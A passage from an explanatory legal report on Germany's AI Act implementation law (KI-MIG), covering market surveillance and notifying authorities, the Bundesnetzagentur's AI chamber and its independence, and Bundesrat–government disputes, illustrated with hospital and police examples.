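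Other products could also be exempted from parts of the AI Act, though less fully than machinery. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission may now limit the Act's application to Section A products where sectoral law already has specific rules for certain AI systems. vbw warns companies that they get this relief only where a Commission act expressly grants it. In such a case, a toy or lift inspectorate would remain the AI Act authority but have fewer duties to enforce.

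### The Bundesrat's case against § 2(2)

The Bundesrat wanted to delete § 2(2) and have the Bundesnetzagentur supervise all AI in Section A products. Article 74(3) of the AI Act allows this in appropriate circumstances, provided the member state ensures coordination with the product authorities. The Bundesrat argued that the draft encouraged duplicate structures at federal and Land level, and that the principle of one authority per product was unsuited to such a complex subject. It also said it wanted to keep the Länder's costs down.

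The government replied that an inspector has to assess the machine, medical device or toy together with its AI, and that a single authority can do this best. It added that the industries concerned had widely asked for this arrangement.

For medical devices, the government has the stronger argument. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the software diagnoses and what a doctor would do with the result, and a medical device inspector is better placed to judge that than a telecommunications regulator. The case is less clear for lifts, because an inspectorate may see very few AI systems in a year, and it would have to maintain expertise for them in each Land or repeatedly consult the coordination centre.

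As a fallback, the Bundesrat asked the government to consider having the Bundesnetzagentur enforce at least the bans in Article 5. It pointed out that § 2(2) goes further than Article 74(3), which concerns high-risk systems and related products. Product inspectors would have to learn about manipulation and social scoring on top of their other AI Act duties. The Bundesregierung rejected this too. It wanted companies to have one authority for bans, high-risk duties and transparency, and noted that the Commission, in its guidelines on the bans, also favours a uniform examination. It stressed that each authority would remain responsible only for its own products.

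This second request was more modest but harder to answer. Few banned practices will turn up in lifts or pressure vessels, so most inspectorates would be preparing for cases they never see. Toys are the exception, because the AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, and a doll that presses a lonely child to keep talking could come close to breaking that ban. If the Bundesnetzagentur enforced the ban and a Land inspectorate enforced everything else, both authorities would examine the same doll's conversations. The government's rule avoids this duplication, at least for dolls without Wi-Fi.

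Neither request succeeded. § 2(2) became law exactly as the government had drafted it.

### How a testing company becomes a notified body

Before some high-risk systems go on sale, an independent company has to test them. § 3 of the KI-MIG determines who authorises these companies, and Articles 28 to 31 of the AI Act set the conditions.

A testing company in Germany first applies to the notifying authority, describing which kinds of AI systems it wants to assess. An assessor then checks whether the company meets Article 31, which requires, among other things, independence from the providers whose systems it tests, sufficient expert staff, confidentiality and liability insurance. If it does, the notifying authority permits the company to carry out assessments and informs the Commission and the other member states. The authority may set a time limit on the permission or attach conditions.

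Under § 3(3), the permission takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects. Article 30 gives them two weeks to object if the application includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. The company may work as a notified body only after this period ends without an objection. It must then report to the notifying authority on matters such as certificates it has refused or withdrawn, and it can be fined up to 50,000 euros under § 15 if it breaches these reporting duties.

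For Section A products, the existing notifying authorities take on the new task. The ZLG, a joint office of the Länder in Bonn, handles medical devices. Its sister office in Munich, the ZLS, handles toys and lifts, and the Bundesnetzagentur handles radio equipment. The bodies that assess the testers also remain the same as under product law. In many fields, this is the DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body.

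A separate sentence on cableways requires the Länder to designate the authority for AI in cableways themselves. A Bavarian ministry notifies cableway testers for the whole country, but it legally acts as a borrowed organ of the federal government, so § 3 could not simply extend its task to AI.

Biometric systems under Annex III, such as facial recognition, are not covered by any product law and had no notifying authority. The DAkkS assesses the companies that test these systems. The authority that Germany must name under the Cyber Resilience Act will authorise and notify the companies, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does so until that authority is named. Germany had not yet named it when the KI-MIG appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026. One sentence in the draft act's memorandum gives the interim role to the Bundesnetzagentur, but this contradicts both the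 sentences that follow it and the act itself. If Germany chooses the BSI under the Cyber Resilience Act, nothing will change for applicants.

The Bundesrat had proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur notify all testers for Section A products during the first twelve months. The government refused, arguing that a temporary appointment would create no legal certainty. This seems right, since a testing company would have had to change authorities just as its first assessments were starting.

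German notifications under § 3 could not begin before 29 July 2026, although the AI Act's rules on notified bodies had applied since 2 August 2025. Companies can check NANDO, the Commission's public database, to see which bodies have since been notified.

### The alleged gap in Annex III

§ 3 covers Section A products and biometrics, but none of the other seven areas of Annex III. The Bundesrat saw this as a gap, arguing that the DAkkS may assess testing companies but cannot notify them, so another body had to be responsible for recruitment software, credit scoring and the other areas left out.

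The Bundesregierung replied that nobody needs a notified body in these areas, and Article 43 of the AI Act confirms this. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III check their own compliance through internal control. A vendor of recruitment software may pay an outside company to test it, but that company need not be a notified body. Only biometric systems may require one. Their provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements, but otherwise it must use a notified body.

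The Commission could later extend third-party assessment to the other areas by delegated act under Article 43(6). § 2 of the German act has a default authority for market surveillance, but § 3 has none for notification, so Germany would then have to amend the German act before a German company could be notified for recruitment software.

If a biometric system that needs third-party assessment is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, Article 43(1) makes the market surveillance authority for that field act as the notified body and do the testing itself. The government named the Bundesnetzagentur for this task and noted that the agency needs no formal recognition. Within the agency, the work should fall to the AI Market Surveillance Chamber, which supervises these systems. The rule does not cover a tool that examines asylum claims without biometrics, because its provider uses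 internal control.

This keeps sensitive police technology away from commercial testers, but the authority that approves a system also investigates later complaints about it, and may have to admit that its own assessment was wrong. Where the customer is a Land police force, the market surveillance authority belongs to the Land and would apparently have to act as the notified body. A vendor that sells the same facial recognition system to several forces could then face several assessments, and the KI-MIG does not provide for one Land to accept another's result.

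### X-ray software in a university hospital

Suppose a company in Munich develops software that detects fractures in X-ray images and sells it to the university hospital in Heidelberg, a public body of the Land Baden-Württemberg. Under EU medical device law, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a notified body's assessment, and this requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

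| Who | Which authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company, as provider | Bavaria's medical device authority | § 2(2) |
| The hospital, as deployer | Probably Baden-Württemberg's medical device authority | § 2(2), overlapping with § 2(6) |
| The notified body, if it is German | ZLG | § 3(1) and (4) |

Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device procedure, so the company does not need two separate assessments. The authorities must first have confirmed the body's expertise in AI. The company may also choose a notified body from another member state. That state's authority then oversees the body, and the ZLG has no role.

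Suppose radiologists in Heidelberg notice the software missing hip fractures in very old patients, because most of its training images came from younger people. Once the high-risk duties apply, the hospital must stop using the system and inform the company and the market surveillance authority. The hospital's own supervisor can check whether trained staff reviewed the software's results and whether the hospital kept the logs. But only the company can retrain the software, so the Bavarian authority has to order the correction. If the notified body should have spotted the weakness, the ZLG can examine whether it is still competent and, in a serious case, restrict or withdraw its notification. If hospitals in Austria also use the software, the BAuA passes the warning to the Austrian authorities and the European Commission.

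The overlap between § 2(2) and § 2(6) affects only the hospital, because the company is not a public body. Both possible supervisors are Land authorities, so the constitutional objection to federal supervision does not apply. The medical device authority is the more likely supervisor.

If Baden-Württemberg chooses a different office for its public bodies, the hospital will have two supervisors, because software that assigns shifts based on nurses' performance is not a medical device and falls only under § 2(6). Neither office could fine the hospital, since § 17(2) exempts public bodies, but the Bavarian authority could fine the company for the same faulty software.

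## Public bodies, police, courts and the media

When a public body uses AI, its supervisor depends first on whether it belongs to the federation or to a Land. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises federal bodies such as the Federal Employment Agency, unless an exception applies. Under § 2(6) of the KI-MIG, authorities designated by Land law supervise the public bodies of the Länder and municipalities, including state schools and universities, most police forces and most courts.

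### Why the Länder supervise their own bodies

A 2025 ministry draft lacked this exception, so the Bundesnetzagentur would have supervised Land bodies too. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025), written for the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute, warned that this might be unconstitutional. Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the Länder run public administration unless it provides otherwise, and the Federal Constitutional Court treats federal and Land administrations as separate in principle. A federal agency that inspected a Land ministry's recruitment software could interfere with the Land's authority over its own staff. The government later added § 2(6) and, in the memorandum to the draft, applied the same reasoning to municipalities and Land tax offices.

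The constitution also prohibits mixed administration, in which federal and Land authorities make decisions together. The Bundesregierung said the coordination centre may therefore advise a Land authority but cannot decide for it.

§ 2(6) leaves each Land to choose its own supervisory authority. The Bundesrat asked for the Länder to have at least twelve months to set up offices, hire staff and pass any necessary legislation. The government refused because the Bundesnetzagentur would have supervised Land bodies in the meantime, and the government considered that unconstitutional even for a year. The rule has therefore applied since 29 July 2026, whether or not a Land was ready. If a Land has not chosen an authority, its general rules on administrative competence have to determine which one is responsible, because on the government's reasoning the Bundesnetzagentur cannot step in. The Bundesnetzagentur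 publishes the designations on its website once the Länder report them.

According to the memorandum, the authorities that the Länder choose to supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and elections must meet the same EU standard of independence as the federal chamber described below. A Land interior ministry could hardly supervise its own police force under that standard. The Land's data protection authority is an obvious candidate, since the AI Act expressly accepts data protection authorities for this task.

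### Media

Under § 2(8), authorities under Land law also supervise AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising. To protect press and broadcasting freedom, the government wants these supervisors to be independent of the state. It expects the bodies that already oversee the media to take on the task.

Supervision depends on how each system is used. The media authority is responsible when a private broadcaster uses AI to write news summaries, but the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the broadcaster's recruitment software. A manufacturer's public relations blog does not count as journalism. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, is the only broadcaster founded under federal law, and its own supervisory rules apply instead.

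### The AI Market Surveillance Chamber

Section 2(5) creates a separate chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for the most sensitive federal uses. The chamber supervises high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the administration of justice, and democratic processes such as elections. It also supervises high-risk biometric systems used for these purposes. Its remit includes private companies, for example one that sells software designed to influence how people vote.

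The chamber consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the president has the casting vote if one member is absent and the others disagree. Under § 4, the chamber must act completely independently and may not seek or accept instructions. It uses the agency's staff and equipment, but staff working for it answer only to its three members. The government modelled it on the agency's existing ruling chambers and gave it responsibility for whole cases, so that it can also open investigations on its own initiative.

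The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year. Its first report, for 2026, is due on 31 March 2027 and will cover only about five months. Like the first evaluation of the act, it will probably come too early to include much about high-risk systems.

Because § 2(5) covers only high-risk systems, the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary staff supervise a simple chatbot that explains asylum procedures. The act does not rule out ministerial instructions to these staff. The position is less clear for a police tool that is banned outright and is not also on the high-risk list.

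Supervision of AI in the courts is also split between federal and Land authorities. The chamber supervises a tool that helps judges at the Federal Court of Justice research the law, while a Land authority supervises the same tool at a regional court. In both cases, Article 74(8) of the AI Act forbids supervisors to interfere with judges' decisions.

### One face-recognition tool, two police forces

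Suppose a company sells software that compares faces from surveillance footage with police photographs. The Federal Police use it to investigate thefts at railway stations, and the police of North Rhine-Westphalia use it to investigate burglaries. Because § 2(6) takes precedence over § 2(5), the chamber supervises only the Federal Police, and an authority under North Rhine-Westphalian law supervises the Land police.

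Suppose tests show that the software wrongly matches women with dark skin more often than other people. The chamber might order the Federal Police to stop using it, while the Land authority might accept it as long as two officers check every match. Neither decision binds the other authority, and the two can only discuss the case in the federal-Land committee.

The company's supervisor is harder to determine. § 2(6) applies when Land bodies use an AI system, and it could also cover the company's duties as vendor. But the constitutional reason for the rule does not apply to a private company, so the chamber can probably order it to correct the software. The company would then have good reason to give both police forces the corrected version.

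§ 4(5) prevents the chamber from reviewing whether remote face recognition was lawfully ordered or used in a particular case. The government wanted to avoid conflicts with the courts, which can already review these decisions. The chamber can still check whether the Federal Police documented a search. The memorandum describes § 4(5) as a limit on market surveillance authorities, but the enacted text mentions only the chamber. North Rhine-Westphalia's authority might therefore be able to examine individual searches unless Land law prevents it.

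The Bundesrat warned that several independent authorities could examine the same police system and reach different results, and that delays could endanger public safety. The government acknowledged both risks in its reply but proposed only close coordination between the authorities.

### Is the chamber independent enough?

The legal argument against the chamber starts with Article 74(8). It requires member states to choose, for these fields, either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Germany chose the second option, so the chamber must meet those conditions.

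| Condition in the directive | German arrangement |
|---|---|
| Complete independence, without instructions | § 4(3) guarantees it |
| Own staff, directed only by the authority's members | Bundesnetzagentur staff, who answer only to the members during this work |
| A separate, public annual budget | The chamber uses the agency's resources |
| Appointment by parliament, government, the head of state or an independent body | The Federal President appoints all three members |
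| Relevant qualifications, particularly in data protection, and statutory requirements for them | The KI-MIG sets none |

Critics doubt that this is enough. Braun and colleagues pointed to the chamber's missing budget and lack of statutory qualifications, and noted that legal scholars see it as a committee within an authority. They suggested copying the professional requirements for the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. The Bundesrat asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, and warned that the EU might otherwise bring infringement proceedings. In the Bundestag committee, the Left party objected that the same people would run both the chamber and the agency. The Greens called for an independent body modelled on Germany's rules for supervising online platforms. The committee rejected the Greens' resolution and left § 4 unchanged.

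The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions. In the memorandum, it cited the ban on instructions, appointment by the Federal President, and the Bundesnetzagentur's founding law, which regulates terms of office and incompatible activities.

The government also argued from the wording of the AI Act. The German version requires a *Behörde*, which usually means a separate administrative agency, but the English version says "authority", which the government reads more broadly. It concluded that an independent unit inside an existing agency could qualify if nobody could instruct or supervise the unit. Braun and colleagues replied that the EU legislature can hardly have had a mere unit inside another agency in mind, since it named data protection authorities as the other option.

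The linguistic argument makes a broad reading of "authority" possible, because all language versions of an EU law are equally binding and courts interpret them in the light of the law's purpose. But the chamber must still meet the directive's other conditions. The memorandum does not explain how it meets the budget requirement or why its members need no data protection expertise. These are the critics' strongest points, and the Bundestag could have dealt with both in a few sentences.

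It is less clear whether the three members' dual role leaves them independent enough. In 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that Austria's data protection commission was not independent enough, although its members took no instructions, because its managing member was a supervised federal official and its office belonged to the Federal Chancellery. The KI-MIG separates the chamber's staff more clearly, at least while they work on the chamber's cases. But the chamber's members still lead an agency that is subject to ministerial instructions in other fields. If a court found the arrangement inadequate, Germany would have to change it, and companies could try to challenge the chamber's orders on the same ground.

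### What the data protection authorities keep

In May 2024 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the federal and Land data protection authorities, called for its members to become market surveillance authorities under the AI Act.

Besides raising concerns about fragmented supervision, the government argued that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. Such experience is useful for checking technical documentation and risk management. Braun and colleagues replied that protecting fundamental rights should come first in policing, migration and justice, and that the federal commissioner also monitors how companies organise their data processing. The government's objection is also hard to reconcile with Article 74(8), because the EU legislature expressly considered data protection authorities suitable for these fields.

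Under § 9(4), market surveillance authorities must involve the data protection authorities in cases that touch on their responsibilities, but do not need their agreement. The Greens proposed that data protection authorities issue binding guidelines for assessing data protection questions, but the committee rejected this too.

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights further powers over Annex III systems. The original version lets them demand a system's AI Act documentation if they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether fundamental rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted them to request the documentation through that authority.

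In the face-recognition case, the federal commissioner could therefore request the documentation on error rates and ask for a test. She also keeps her powers under data protection law, but the chamber decides whether the software complies with the AI Act.

### Special protection for public bodies

The Bundesnetzagentur can investigate a federal tax or customs authority's use of AI to administer taxes and duties without the Finance Ministry's agreement, but it needs that agreement before it takes enforcement measures (§ 2(7)). If an AI tool breaches the AI Act, the agency proposes a measure and can set the ministry a reasonable deadline. If the agency and the ministry do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

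The government based this rule on the constitutional position of the federal tax administration and said the transfer would ensure that someone resolved the breach. It also stressed that the ministry must act independently and impartially. But the ministry supervises the customs authority and can take over the case by withholding its agreement. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires market surveillance authorities to be impartial.

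The same procedure protects the VBL pension institution, which is older than the Basic Law and belongs to neither the federal nor the Land administration. The committee added the VBL because the Finance Ministry supervises most of its work.

Under § 9(3), a market surveillance authority that finds a breach by a public body must normally inform the body's supervising authority and let it comment before taking measures. In urgent cases it can act without waiting for comment, unless the body is a law enforcement authority. The chamber must therefore hear the interior ministry before acting against the Federal Police, even if a tool is causing immediate harm, although it can presumably set a very short deadline. According to the memorandum, the duty does not apply to Land bodies, but the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt refers to the definitions of both federal and Land bodies.

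Inspectors generally may not collect data from public bodies if this would endanger confidential sources or classified information (§ 11(5)). They may still process such data in individual cases if their work requires it and they take the necessary security precautions. The act does not say who decides whether their work requires it, so a police force and the chamber could disagree about access to a file.

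Tax secrecy offers less protection, because tax authorities must disclose protected data if a market surveillance authority explains why it needs them (§ 11(6)). The Bundesrat wanted to delete this rule and limit inspections to a system's architecture, without access to real taxpayers' data. The government refused, but pointed out that the authority for federal tax offices would not gain access to the Länder's tax data.

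Public bodies also pay no fines for breaches of the AI Act (§ 17(2)). This exemption is probably lawful. Article 99(8) requires member states to lay down "to what extent" authorities can fine public bodies, but it sets no minimum, so the extent could be zero. One could argue that the AI Act requires at least some fines, because it leaves out the word "whether" from the corresponding GDPR wording, "whether and to what extent".

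Exempting public bodies from fines weakens enforcement. The EU legislature evidently saw some value in fining public bodies, because Article 100 allows the European Data Protection Supervisor to fine EU institutions up to 1.5 million euros. German federal law also generally rules out penalty payments to force public authorities to comply. If a federal authority ignored an order, the Bundesnetzagentur would have to rely mainly on the authority's own superiors, public criticism or the courts.

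### The Bundesrat's plans for shared supervision

The Bundesrat made two proposals to reduce the number of separate assessments. The first would have let one or more Länder transfer supervision of their public bodies to the Bundesnetzagentur or another federal authority by signing a treaty with the federation. The Bundesrat cited a December 2025 agreement in which the chancellor and the heads of the Land governments had named the AI Act as a suitable area for pooling administrative work. It also suggested amending the Basic Law.

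The second concerned tax software, which the Länder develop together in a programme called KONSENS. One Land writes a program and all of them use it. If Bavaria developed an AI tool that selects tax returns for closer examination, up to 16 authorities could assess the same software. The Bundesrat wanted the authority responsible for the Bavarian tax administration to assess it once. That authority's conclusion would have applied in every Land that used the tool without changing its regulated functions. German tax law already has a similar rule for data protection.

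The government replied to both proposals only that it was examining them. Neither appears among the committee's amendments or in the enacted § 2.

The tax proposal would have been easier to carry out because it kept supervision within the Länder. Without it, the other 15 authorities can still follow Bavaria's assessment voluntarily, but one of them could stop a tool that the rest consider lawful. Under Recital 59 of the AI Act, systems intended specifically for tax authorities' administrative procedures should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so many such tools will have few duties, which limits this risk in practice.

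Transferring supervision to the federation is harder constitutionally. The Bundesnetzagentur says the Länder may delegate supervision to it, but the KI-MIG has no clause providing for this. The government's objection to federal supervision of Land bodies would still apply, and under German constitutional law the federation and the Länder generally cannot waive the division of administrative powers by agreement. A constitutional amendment would be the safest basis. The Länder could instead try to pool the work among themselves by treaty. The government left open whether one Land's assessment could bind the others, saying this depended mainly on the Länder's own constitutional law.
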